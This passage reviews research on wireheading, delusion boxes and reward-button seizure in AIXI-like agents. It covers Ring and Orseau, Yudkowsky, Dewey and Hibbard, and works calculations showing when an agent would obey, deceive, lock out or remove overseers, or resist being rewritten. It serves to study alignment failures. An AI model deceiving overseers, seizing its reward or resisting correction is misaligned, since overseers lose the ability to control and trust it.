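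A test of this weakness in *AIXIjs* placed a square that emitted random noise beside the agents' starting point. Two versions of Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent stopped exploring and watched the noise for the rest of the run. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), likewise concludes that such agents do badly in random environments. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) repaired the agent by having it maximize the change in its own beliefs. Tossing a coin whose odds the agent already knows doesn't change its beliefs, so the repaired agent should ignore a delusion box that tosses coins. In the *AIXIjs* test, it ignored the noise and explored normally.

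Ring and Orseau suggested that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it was the only one of the four that behaved as designed. This seems a poor recommendation for anyone who wants an agent to do a particular task, such as cleaning a floor. Orseau describes the knowledge-seeking agent as fully autonomous and needing no teacher, and its goal is to explore its whole world. It has no reward channel, so it can't wirehead, but its owner also can't use rewards to direct it. Hibbard made a similar objection, that its utility and horizon are too specialized to help with other kinds of agents, and proposed model-based utility functions instead.

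### Which steps are proofs

Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" and backed them with "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, though they gave proofs where they could. Hibbard warned that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs.

The algebra for the reward maximizer and the goal-seeking agent is sound. Either agent will use the box if it assigns the box a high enough probability and the box works as described. Ring and Orseau assume that this probability rises far enough but don't prove it, and the assumption can fail because of the trouble with exploration. They also expected each learning agent to end up behaving like a counterpart that knows its environment from the start, but didn't prove this for the four agents.

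That expectation matters most for the knowledge-seeking agent. The formal statement covers only the version of this agent that already knows the environment, and it rules out only *consistent* use of the box. The agent could still use the box occasionally, and this can be harmless. For example, a program that turned every camera image upside down would lose no information.

Wyeth and Hutter wrote in 2025 that Orseau's setting suggests a wide class of utility functions for AIXI-like agents but doesn't develop them rigorously. Part of the difficulty is that some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions at some point, so a general theory must assign a value to histories that break off. One option is to treat the break as the agent's death, but Wyeth and Hutter knew of no strong argument that the two coincide. This gap doesn't affect the simple case of an agent that sets its reward to 1,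 but it is a reason not to cite the 2011 paper as if it contained a theorem about every possible agent.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

The agents discussed so far are immortal and have nothing to lose by using the delusion box. They also exist outside their environment, which Ring and Orseau thought was unrealistic. A real robot's program is stored on a chip that is part of its environment.

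Orseau and Ring (2011) had begun to address this problem in a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*. They let an agent modify its own code in a world that could read the code but not change it, then presented the same four types of agent with what they called the Simpleton Gambit. According to *Simpleton Gambit*, on the online forum LessWrong, the agent is offered a larger reward than it could get any other way, but it must first turn itself into something that can only repeat a default action. A utility maximizer accepts. If it was mistaken about the offer, it does very badly, because it can no longer do anything about it.

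For the cleaning robot, the offer might be a reward of 1 every evening in exchange for becoming a machine that only drives forward. If the robot expects less reward from cleaning, it should accept, because it values its intelligence only as a means to reward.

Everitt and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. The robot that accepts the gambit can meet both conditions, since it foresees that it will become a simpleton and judges that outcome by reward, its current utility function. "Harmless" here therefore means harmless by the agent's own standard, and the owner might still object to having a robot that only drives forward.

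### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In the second half of the delusion-box paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. The code is stored in the inner environment, and an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. Each action now has a third part, the code the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns the code the agent will actually run, which may be different.

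An agent in this position can't take for granted that it will still be making the decisions tomorrow. This changes the value equation:

$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t(h',c(h'))\bigr],\qquad h'=hao$$

Here *o″* is what the agent perceives, *c* is its new code, and *c*(*h′*) is the action that this code would choose. The earlier equations contain a maximum because the agent assumed that it would pick the best action at every later step. The maximum is gone because the agent now predicts what its future code will do, good or bad, and evaluates the result by its present utility function.

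Ring and Orseau added a fifth agent for comparison, the survival agent. Its utility is 1 if its code matches the original and 0 otherwise, and it has the same horizon as the reinforcement-learning agent. This makes it cautious. In one of their examples, choosing action 0 causes the environment to delete the agent's code for one step and then restore it. Once the agent considers this sufficiently likely, it never chooses action 0 again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless or even useful.

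### The simpleton and the survival agent

Ring and Orseau argued that, in a special case with two conditions, a reward maximizer with a delusion box would behave exactly like the survival agent.

1. The environment can leave the agent as it is or turn it into a simpleton, and nothing else. The simpleton performs the same action forever, has the box report a reward of 0, and always proposes itself as the next code.
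2. The agent's observations have enough room for everything that the inner environment sends out, including the true reward, alongside the reward that the box has altered. The agent can therefore set its reward to 1 and still see the world as it is.

As long as the agent keeps its code, it has the box deliver a reward of 1, since anything less would not be optimal. If it loses its code, it becomes the simpleton and gets 0. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is how the survival agent's utility is defined. Since their horizons are also the same, the two agents make the same choices.

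This result covers only agents that already know their environment, but Ring and Orseau thought it reasonable to assume that learning agents would come to behave the same way. They also thought the result had a more general meaning, and that real reward maximizers with access to a delusion box could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances".

The first condition restricts the result more than this suggests. Suppose the owner could replace the robot's code with that of a different simpleton, one that only keeps the reward at 1. The robot would have no reason to resist, because it would lose no reward. As in the Simpleton Gambit, a reward maximizer accepts becoming a simpleton that gets a reward of 1 and resists becoming one that gets 0, so it protects its code only when its supply of reward depends on that code.

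In practice it often would, because most ways of wiping or repairing a robot would also end its tampering, and an owner who discovered the box would be unlikely to leave it running. Ring and Orseau's more general claim is therefore plausible, but it relies on facts about what people would do to such a robot, and the special case assumes those facts.

The second condition gives the reward maximizer an advantage over the other agents that use the box, because it doesn't have to blind itself and can keep watching for danger (the paper notes that a human drug user is worse off in this respect). The prediction-seeking agent, however, has to replace its whole view of the world with something predictable. Ring and Orseau called this a "cruel dilemma" because the agent needs information about its surroundings to live longer, but taking in that information means making prediction errors. They expected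 its optimal version to behave much like the survival agent too, but thought the learning version might find the box hard to resist.

The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't turn into a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argued this for a closely related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. That agent has to keep its code to be surprised at all, but if it merely stayed intact, it would soon run out of surprises. The knowledge-seeking agent still has a motive to survive, because it can't learn anything after somebody has turned it into a simpleton. So even the one agent that avoids the delusion box has a reason to stop people from changing it.

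### Hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating

The paper comes closest to predicting how an agent might treat people when it discusses the goal-seeking agent. This agent has to replace its observations to fake reaching the goal, and it can't see danger coming while it does so. Ring and Orseau thought that it might first try to reach a safe state in the inner environment "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment", and then use the box for as long as it needed. Alternatively, it might pursue the goal honestly and never use the box, unless honest pursuit was more dangerous.

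They gave no derivation or example for this remark. Hiding could mean staying out of sight or concealing evidence, and eliminating threats could mean locking a door or killing somebody. Negotiation more clearly suggests another party with something to offer, although the text mentions only the environment.

The goal-seeking agent may need its code to be safe for just a short time, because it can reach its goal only once. For example, the robot whose goal is to see four clean corners needs four undisturbed steps with the delusion box. A reward maximizer tries to get a reward of 1 at every step within its horizon, so a threat to its code matters throughout that period.

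### Where people come in

In both halves of the paper, rewards are numbers that come out of the inner environment, and no person gives them. A person could be one of their causes, but the equations don't depend on that.

In the first half, this leaves an agent with a working box no reason to deceive anyone. The owner can't see the program in the box, and couldn't do anything about it if they did. They will notice that the robot has stopped cleaning, but their anger can't harm it. A lie couldn't raise its reward, which is already 1, and there is no danger for it to avoid by lying.

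Once the environment can rewrite the agent's code, the owner's opinion matters to the agent again. Suppose the robot has set its reward to 1 and has 1,000 evenings left. Each evening the floor is dirty, there is a 20% chance that the owner will wipe the robot's code and turn it into the simpleton. If the robot does nothing, it can expect about five evenings of reward. If cleaning every evening lowers the risk to 0.1% per evening, it can expect about 632 evenings by cleaning. So it cleans, even though the button no longer affects its reward, and the owner believes that the reward is working as intended.

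Ring and Orseau's second condition helps the robot here. Because the robot can still see the true reward, it knows every evening whether the owner pressed the button, and can use this to judge how safe it is.

Instead of deceiving the owner, the robot could lock the owner out for good. If the attempt carried a single 10% risk of being wiped, the robot could expect 900 evenings of reward, which is better than 632, so it would stop cleaning and lock the door. But if cleaning brought the risk down to 0.01% per evening, the robot could expect about 952 evenings by keeping the owner content, and it would go on cleaning. These examples go beyond the paper, but they follow from its equations once the inner environment contains somebody who might wipe the code.

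The change also weakens the assumption that nobody can see what the box is doing. The environment still can't access the box's program directly, but it can now read the agent's code, which determines what programs the agent will send to the box. An owner who understood the code well enough could predict that the robot would tamper with its reward.

Ring and Orseau mentioned people in their next paper on the subject, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012). They moved the agent's memory into the environment along with its code, and had the environment run the code as well. They illustrated the result with another survival agent, a pattern of cells on a grid that has to keep a part of itself, its "heart", intact. It is threatened by gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. The agent can dodge gliders but can't deceive them.

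In a different example, Orseau and Ring observed that an agent of this kind could predict that humans will update it with new sensors or more efficient code, which AIXI can't do even in principle. They presented these updates as improvements, but a reward maximizer with a working delusion box would have no use for better sensors, and it would accept new code only if it expected the code to maintain its reward.

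## Yudkowsky and Dewey on seizing the reward button

Ring and Orseau gave their agents a delusion box, which let the agents interfere with their rewards from the start. A real agent would probably start out weak, with people watching it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from 2003 on that such an AI might behave well while people could correct it and turn against them once they no longer could. In 2011, Daniel Dewey gave a general reason for a reward maximizer to try to control the source of its rewards. Together, these arguments predict an agent that first pleases its overseers and later takes the reward button from them.

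### The selfish AI of 2003

Yudkowsky made this argument in 2003, in a mailing-list exchange with Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente. Goertzel expected to teach an AI morality largely through experience, by reinforcing good behavior and learning what else was needed as he went. Yudkowsky replied that an AI taught this way could seem to learn everything correctly until it became much more intelligent than its programmers, and then wipe out humanity as a side effect of something else.

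In his example, a programmer believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest, and that an AI's intelligence can grow at most linearly. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI, tells it that cooperation serves its interests, and punishes it whenever it doesn't cooperate. The young AI relies on the programmer for most of its information, so it cooperates, just as the programmer expected.

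Later, the AI realizes that the programmer is wrong about two things. A superintelligence would gain more by turning humans into raw material for computers than by trading with them, and the AI's intelligence is growing much faster than linearly. The AI also knows about deception, because any explanation of why selfish agents should cooperate must also explain the cheating that cooperation is supposed to prevent.

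The AI therefore invents a plausible theory about how humans and AIs will get rich together, and presents it to the programmer as its current thinking. It has inferred that the programmer expects it to become about as clever as Einstein, so it offers to design a greatly improved antibiotic if it is allowed to experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, it has turned the solar system into computing hardware.

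This AI has a clear reason to lie, because the programmer controls its access to protein synthesis. But Yudkowsky described it as selfish, not as a formal reward maximizer. It has no reward button or numerical reward, and it seems to want computing power. The story is about an agent that needs help from people whose interests conflict with its own. Applying it to a reward maximizer requires a further argument that such an agent's interests also conflict with its overseers'.

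Yudkowsky did think the problem extended to reward maximizers. In the same message, he offered to show that Goertzel's training strategy would wipe out humanity if someone used it on AIXI, and challenged Goertzel to spot the failure first. He liked AIXI as a test because its definition is complete, so nobody could defend it by appealing to features they would add later, as he thought Hibbard had done in a similar argument. Goertzel said he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI. He also doubted that he would learn much about Novamente, which his team understood far better, by spending a few spare moments on AIXI.

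Goertzel accepted that a silent failure could happen, but fairly complained that nothing in Yudkowsky's writings supported even a rough estimate of its probability. Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on human mistakes and so can't be formally proved, and that his confidence came from an unpublished theory too long to explain. The antibiotic offer works only on a programmer with particular false beliefs. But a selfish AI that finds cooperation useful and an AI that actually values cooperation can behave identically while someone is correcting them, and this part of the argument doesn't depend on the theory or on the programmer's beliefs.

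### AIXI and the button

Yudkowsky's later posts are about AIXI itself. He wrote them in January 2005 on SL4, a mailing list for discussing advanced future technology. In a wiki entry, Dixon-Luinenburg and AlexMennen (2013) summarize his argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. They consider this similar to the delusion box, which came six years later. As they summarize it, the argument predicts wireheading but does not involve lies or threats.

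In a later online discussion, Yudkowsky added a period in which the AI obeys its trainers. Another participant had argued that trainers would catch a badly behaved AI early. In that participant's example, an AI asked to knit a sweater knits a tiny one to save yarn, and its trainers scold it. The participant argued that an AI trained this way from the beginning would learn to ask people what they mean and to show them its plans before it acts. If it couldn't learn that, they would scrap it long before anyone asked it to make humanity happy.

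Yudkowsky agreed that an AIXI-like AI would behave this way, but only while it was young. It would have learned to avoid whatever caused its humans to type "Bad AI!" At first it could do that only by asking for clarification, but once it was powerful enough, it could stop them from typing. He wrote that such AIs wipe out their users and take over their own reward buttons "as soon as they can do so safely", and said Hutter had conceded this in the 2012 dispute. He thought the problem was so deadly because people would take the early good behavior as reliable evidence that the AI was working correctly.

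The young AI in this version doesn't need to lie unless somebody asks about its long-term plans or it has to hide preparations for taking the button. It asks questions because the answers help it please its users, and it knits good sweaters. The 2003 AI lied because it needed something it couldn't have got by answering honestly.

The other participant replied that the AI didn't need to wipe anyone out. It could build a spaceship and leave with the button, which would be simpler and less risky, since nobody would seriously bother to chase it. Weaker AIs guarding resources might also make a takeover too dangerous to attempt. These are good objections to the prediction that the AI will kill its users, but it would still have a reason to take the button, because a reward maximizer tries to make sure that nobody interrupts its reward. It might kill people, lock them out or leave, depending on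 which is safest for it.

### When waiting pays

The phrase "as soon as they can do so safely" doesn't specify how low the risk must be before an agent acts, or how long the agent would wait.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left. Honest work earns it an average reward of 0.6 per step, and tampering with the reward signal would earn it 1. If overseers catch it tampering, they stop the agent at once and it receives no more reward.

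| Plan | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly throughout | 1,000 × 0.6 | 600 |
| Tamper now; nobody is guarding the signal | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 |
| Tamper now; overseers stop it half the time | 0.5 × 1,000 | 500 |
| Work for 100 steps, then tamper; overseers stop it 10% of the time | 100 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 900 | 870 |
| Mislead the people who rate its work, throughout | 1,000 × 0.9 | 900 |

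If nobody is guarding the reward signal, the agent tampers immediately. If overseers would stop it half the time, it prefers honest work, which has an expected reward of 600, compared with 500 for tampering. But if it can spend the first 100 steps reducing their chance of stopping it to 10% while still doing its job, it expects 60 from the work and 810 from the tampering, a total of 870, so it obeys first and tampers later. It might reduce the risk by hiding evidence, which is deceptive, or simply by building a strong lock.

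Let *h* be the reward per step for honest work, *N* the number of steps left, *w* the number of steps the agent waits, and *q* the chance that overseers stop it when it finally tampers. Waiting and then tampering is better than working honestly to the end when

$$hw+(1-q)(N-w)>hN\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 1-q>h$$

The length of the wait doesn't change the agent's choice, as long as some steps remain afterwards. If the preparations took 900 steps instead of 100, the agent would still expect 540 + 90 = 630, which is more than 600. A long record of good work is therefore weak evidence that an agent of this kind will never tamper.

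Removing the overseers can also increase the agent's expected reward. When the agent is ready to tamper, the remaining 10% risk lowers its expected reward by 90 (a tenth of 900). It would remove the overseers first if this eliminated the risk and the expected loss from trying, including the chance of failure, were less than 90.

If the agent can mislead its raters into giving it 0.9 per step, it expects 900 without touching the machinery, which is more than 870. It would then prefer tampering only if it could get the risk below 10%. At a risk of exactly 10%, misleading the raters for the first 100 steps and then tampering would also give it an expected 900. This assumes that the raters never find out. If each step brought a one-in-a-thousand chance that they would find out and stop the agent, it would expect only about 569 from misleading them, less than from honest work.

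With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent gains nothing by waiting 100 steps to tamper, because it doesn't count reward after that. Tampering now is worth 50 to it and working is worth 60, so it chooses to work. But a short horizon doesn't make it trustworthy. If the overseers get careless and their chance of stopping it falls to 10%, tampering becomes worth 90, and the agent tampers at once.

The example also assumes that the agent knows people can stop it. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm noted that a reinforcement learning agent might hijack its own reward but be unable to protect or improve its hardware, because it doesn't model itself. Such an agent might not realize that it should wait, so it could tamper early and get caught. In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne stated formal assumptions for arguments of this kind.

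### Would a trained agent want the button?

AIXI maximizes reward by definition, but the participant who proposed the spaceship thought an AI that people train with rewards would probably end up pursuing something else. The AI would first learn that reward comes from doing what humans want, and this idea would shape all its later thinking. When it thought of pressing the button itself, it would judge the thought by that idea and reject it. It would be stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small change can improve. The participant conceded that AIXI would not get stuck this way, but expected that AIs trained by most realistic methods would.

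A second participant gave a more detailed version. Suppose an operator rewards a robot arm for writing prime numbers on a blackboard. The training software builds a model that predicts the reward from the arm's movements, the chalk marks, and whether the number is prime. The robot then picks actions that score well in this model. Pressing the button puts no new primes on the board, so it scores nothing. The robot might even foresee that pressing the button would lead the software to change its model, and ask people to keep its arm away from the button so it can go on writing primes.

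A third participant answered that the robot keeps learning after it becomes good at primes. If the operator starts rewarding square numbers instead, the robot will switch to squares. By the same process, if it finds out that pressing the button brings more reward, it will learn to press the button.

This seems right for a robot that has pressed the button and had its model updated by the result. It is less clear why a robot that has never pressed the button would start. AIXI would consider it, because its hypotheses cover actions it hasn't tried. A trained robot would start only if it pressed the button by accident, or if it had a model good enough to predict the result and a planner that optimizes for the reward itself. So the argument that an agent obeys and then seizes the button is strong for AIXI, but for trained systems it depends on what the training produces.

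### Dewey's reward maximizers

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), published in the same conference proceedings as Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box, is about agents far more intelligent than people. It starts from I. J. Good's theory of an intelligence explosion, in which very intelligent machines repeatedly improve themselves, making our future depend on their goals. Dewey argued that in the real world, reinforcement learning can produce only agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. Since this isn't a human goal, he expected such agents to often work at cross-purposes with people.

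An appendix to Dewey's draft, "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly", argued that such agents characteristically hijack whatever gives them reward. Dewey explained in an online discussion of the draft that, to get more reward, a reward maximizer will predict what its rewarder is going to do and may manipulate the rewarder. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) add that an agent that depends on human users for its rewards will try to replace them with a more reliable source of reward.

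Dewey's argument therefore supports both overseer manipulation and wireheading. It makes manipulation possible without requiring deception. The agent has a reason to replace people because a person who rewards it 60% of the time is a worse source of reward than a machine that always rewards it. It has a reason to obey first only if its users could stop it from replacing them, as in the example with 1,000 steps. Still, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes AIXI's descent into reward hijacking as "eventual", which allows for some useful work beforehand.

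Dewey looked for designs without this problem. In the draft, he defined an "O-maximizer". Like Ring and Orseau's general agent, it has a utility function *U* over its history instead of a reward signal.

Dewey proved that O-maximizers, unlike reward maximizers, have no characteristic behavior, because any agent can be written as one. Take any agent *A*, and let *U* be 1 if every action in the history is the one that *A* would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. The O-maximizer with this utility function does exactly what *A* does. (One reader objected that it only simulates *A* and then labels *A*'s choice as the best, so the utility function plays no real part in the choice.) Since *A* could be an agent that hijacks its reward, replacing the reward signal with a utility function doesn't by itself make an agent safe, and its safety depends on which function the designers choose.

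Designers may not be able to write down the right utility function, so Dewey also proposed "value learners", which start out unsure which utility function is correct and learn about it from experience. The designers only have to tell the agent what counts as evidence. Such an agent needs one set of probabilities for what will happen in the world and another for which utility function is correct, and Dewey specified neither. A critic of the draft thought this was a common trap in AI design, because researchers can always hide the hard problems in the parts they plan to fill in later.

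### Objections from Welch, Hibbard and Tyler

The critics mostly accepted what Dewey had written about reward maximizers. They doubted that his alternatives were any different.

Tyler (2011) recommended the draft in a newsgroup thread, also titled *Learning What to Value*. Curt Welch replied that he agreed with the appendix but thought it applied equally to O-maximizers. He argued that any agent somebody builds will contain hardware that calculates the expected value, so it will consist of two machines, one that calculates a value and another that picks actions to maximize it. A sufficiently intelligent agent will realize that it could modify the first machine, so wireheading is always an option.

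Dewey replied that being able to rewrite its utility function does not give an agent a motive to do so. An O-maximizer judges possible futures by its current utility function. If that function gives clean floors a high score, rewriting it to give dirty floors a perfect score would lead to dirty floors, which the current function scores badly. A reward maximizer, by contrast, tries to maximize its future reward, whatever produces it.

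Dewey's answer is correct for an agent that actually evaluates futures this way. Welch's objection matters when engineers try to build one. If they train the action-selecting part to get high numbers from the part that calculates value, they may end up with a reward maximizer that generates its rewards internally. As a partial defense, Welch suggested tying the reward so closely to the rest of the machinery that an agent would break itself before it could benefit from tampering.

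Hibbard made a mathematical version of the objection. For any O-maximizer, he set the reward at the last step equal to the expected utility of the agent's history and all earlier rewards to 0. He argued that a reward maximizer with these rewards will behave exactly like the O-maximizer, so if reward maximizers behave badly, O-maximizers should too. Dewey answered that rewards come from the environment as part of what the agent observes, and that nobody can set their values just by defining them.

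Dewey's argument is stronger than Hibbard's. Hibbard's construction guarantees that the reward matches the utility of the history, which leaves the agent nothing to tamper with. If engineers built a device to send those rewards, the agent could interfere with it. The guarantee would then no longer hold, and the two kinds of agent would behave differently.

Tyler was more worried about fake utility. If an agent's utility function depends on what it observes, the agent could leave that function alone and put a video screen in front of its own camera, much as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses the delusion box. Another reader proposed calling this the Pornography Problem to distinguish it from wireheading. Tyler asked how designers could tell a system to maximize temperature itself rather than its perception of temperature.

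Dewey's distinction between present and future utility functions doesn't solve this problem, and Yudkowsky also thought the problem was unsolved. In a later exchange with Karnofsky, he wrote that AIXI's equation could easily be adapted to maximize any function of its sense data, but not a feature of the outside world. AIXI's hypotheses might describe the world in terms of atoms, quarks or anything else, so designers have no fixed part of them to identify as representing a clean floor.

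Tyler also objected that reward maximizers don't have to behave badly. With enough false memories from before its "birth", an AIXI-like agent could learn to produce any finite sequence of actions, provided it didn't destroy itself. This is true in principle, but it shows only that designers could restrain the agent by controlling what it believes. They would have to prepare it in advance for everything it might observe, up to some limit. Dewey's prediction concerns an agent that can work out the truth for itself.

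Tyler also expected wireheading to become serious only relatively late, after AI had done a lot to make the world smarter. This timing is less reassuring if Yudkowsky was right that the agent would wait until it was hard to stop.

Welch imagined putting sensors in people's brains and broadcasting their reward signals to robots, which would then try to keep everyone happy. Welch considered this a form of value learning, but noted that the robots could still wirehead themselves by blocking the human signals or sending fake ones.

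Dewey acknowledged during the discussion that his account of wireheading had not convinced people and needed strengthening. At the conference, he found that most people understood why powerful reinforcement learners would behave badly, but almost nobody thought the problem was urgent. Some told him that their own systems had many reward signals, such as hunger, boredom and loneliness. Having many signals wouldn't remove the incentive to tamper, since an agent that adds them up gains by tampering with any of them.

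Hibbard later accepted Dewey's point about reward maximizers. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he admitted that the AI he had proposed ten years before Dewey's paper would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He called this an example of the general problem that Hutter and Dewey had described.

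## Hibbard (2001–2012) on agents rewarded for human happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column for the journal *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard suggested that machines much cleverer than people should get their rewards from human happiness instead of a reward button. The machines would read happiness from faces, voices and body language. Critics predicted that such a machine would delete its own reward system, fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, or switch on people's pleasure centers and leave them on. Hibbard rejected these predictions, but in 2012 he admitted to an error very close to the one in the last prediction.

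### Love in place of laws

The column starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Hibbard thought laws are always ambiguous and worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to love all humans instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's expressions. They would then hard-wire the result into a more complex machine, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness, and would treat its predictions as rewards.

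For the cleaning robot, this would mean replacing the button with a camera pointed at the owner's face and a program that scores the smile. The owner would no longer decide whether to give a reward. Instead, the owner's feelings would affect their expression, the program would score that expression, and the score would be stored as the reward in the robot's memory. The robot could interfere at any of these steps, and Hibbard's critics disagreed with him about several of them.

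Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximized average happiness might get reinforcement for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He therefore warned against reducing its values to a single number and offered a mother's love for each of her children as a better model. He also thought giving machines any values in their own interest would be very dangerous. But the column has no formula for weighing one person's happiness against another's, and a machine choosing between actions needs some way to do this.

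### Deleting the reinforcement system

In December 2002, Yudkowsky objected on the SL4 mailing list that a simple system running on positive and negative reinforcement would break down almost as soon as it could modify itself. After a reply from Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: FAI and SSSM*, explained the argument in more detail:

1. The system contains reinforcement modules, which change its goals in response to what it senses.
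2. At any given time, it judges possible futures by the goals it has then. This includes futures in which it has modified itself.
3. If the modules change its goals, it will later act on the new goals, and the results will suit its present goals less well.
4. It therefore removes the modules.

Suppose the cleaning robot has learned to value clean floors, but its owner has begun to smile most on quiet evenings. The robot predicts that a few weeks of these smiles will make it value quiet and stop vacuuming. That outcome is bad by its current goals, so it disconnects the recognizer.

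The robot gets no extra reward and hasn't deceived, threatened or altered its owner, so this is neither wireheading nor overseer manipulation. But the owner can no longer correct the robot, which will keep whatever goals it had when it first became able to rewrite itself. It might hide what it has done if the owner could reconnect the recognizer, though Yudkowsky didn't discuss this.

Hibbard replied the same day that Yudkowsky seemed to have a crude kind of reinforcement learning in mind (Hibbard, 2002). A robust kind has to solve the temporal credit assignment problem, which means working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. To do this it needs a simulation model of the world, and Hibbard expected planning and reasoning about goals to emerge from that model. Yudkowsky answered that he had assumed a model all along, because a system without one could never do anything as creative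 as writing a program. He was right that a model doesn't solve the problem he had raised. If anything, a model makes that problem worse, because the system needs one to foresee that its goals will change.

The argument depends on what the system's goals are. AIXI's only goal is to maximize the rewards it receives, and no reward can change that goal. It would expect no further reward if it removed the source, so it would keep the source or tamper with it. Yudkowsky's conclusion applies to a system that reinforcement has taught to pursue a different goal, like the robot arm whose goal is to write prime numbers. Hibbard's machine could be either kind, because the column describes happiness as the machine's basic value but also describes reinforcement as a way to guide what it learns.

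In the same message, Yudkowsky asked how the design would recover if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted. A machine that had deleted its reinforcement modules couldn't recover, because nobody could teach it anything else.

### Mannequins and smiling faces

Yudkowsky's other objection is better known. Hibbard quoted an early version of it, from May 2003, in his reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003). According to Yudkowsky, a machine that valued happy expressions would be satisfied with a euphoria drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work as long as it could not replace humans with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the resulting fight.

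Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would not settle for this. A baby first loves its mother for simple things like warmth, milk and smiles, but as it learns, it connects these to a much richer set of values about her. Hibbard wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He thought an intelligent machine would similarly come to equate happiness with things like family life, freedom and a meaningful vocation.

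The comparison with people assumes that the machine would develop as they do. Yudkowsky had argued the year before that evolution produced human altruism through very specific pressures, which an AI would not share, and that reinforcement alone would not reproduce that altruism. Learning that family life usually makes people smile would not give a machine a reason to value family life if it found an easier way to get smiles.

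In a 2006 draft book chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky used the 2001 column as an example of technical failure, this time with smiley faces in place of mannequins. He asked whether a network trained on human smiles would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, and whether a superintelligence hard-wired with this network would cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called these assumptions contradictory, because the AI would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

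If an AI's planner and recognizer are separate, the AI can know that the smiling faces are fakes and still be rewarded for them, because its reward depends on the recognizer's output. Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that nobody gives the AI its code to review and return if the code does the wrong thing, because the AI *is* the code. He also thought its trainers would have no chance to correct the error. A young AI can't fill the galaxy with faces, so nobody would train it to classify them as "not a smile". Once it could make them, there would be so many that they would outweigh any frowns from the trainers.

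Hibbard gave some ground the next day. In a second message (Hibbard, 2006), he repudiated the hard-wired recognizer and pointed to a 2004 paper of his in which the AI never stops learning what happiness looks like, with people's agreement as the reinforcement. He still thought that long-term human happiness should be the AI's basic value. He asked Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence or at friendliness, and to attack a stronger version of the proposal. In this version, the AI:

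- recognizes people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning how to do so;
- counts a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people;
- combines people's happiness by averaging or something similar, so that it gains nothing by simply increasing their number;
- gives more weight to unhappiness than to happiness;
- models what makes each person happy in the long term;
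- models how people affect one another's happiness.

Yudkowsky answered on 12 June 2006 that he was talking about a failure of friendliness, and that Hibbard had confused telling two things apart with classifying them as people would wish. He illustrated this with an old story, which may not be true, about an army project to train a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks all came from cloudy days, so the network learned to detect cloudy days. It could tell the photographs apart, but it used a rule that fitted every example and wasn't the one its trainers intended. Similarly, if an AI is trained to tell human smiles from dogs, cats and boats, a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits the examples just as well as one that doesn't.

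Yudkowsky was right that a more intelligent AI would not automatically choose the rule its trainers wanted. But the argument shows only that the AI might count the faces as smiles. The rule it learns depends on its learning method and its examples. The case for expecting trouble is stronger if the faces stand for any easily made counterfeit. A powerful AI would search through everything it could build for whatever scores best, and a single serious mistake in the recognizer would be enough to give a counterfeit the top score.

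Yudkowsky thought the 2004 version would fail in the same way, because the AI could build tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" in place of human agreement. He dismissed the six-point version as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

That criticism was too harsh on averaging, at least. Suppose the recognizer gives everything it counts as a person a score from 0 to 1, and 1,000 real people score 0.6 on average. If the AI adds a million crude figures that score 0.1 each, the total rises from 600 to 100,600, but the average falls to about 0.1. So an AI that maximizes the total will build even very unconvincing figures, while one that maximizes the average will not. Averaging doesn't help against convincing figures, though, because a million that score 0.95 each would raise the average to almost 0.95.

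Making tiny smiling faces is closer to wireheading than to manipulating overseers. The AI doesn't alter the recognizer but feeds it fake input, so its reward no longer depends on anyone's happiness. Once the AI is powerful enough, it has no need to deceive anybody. Before then it might deceive its programmers, because the smiles it can get from a few people are negligible compared with those it could manufacture later. It would please them mainly to keep them from switching it off.

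### Pleasure centers and life satisfaction

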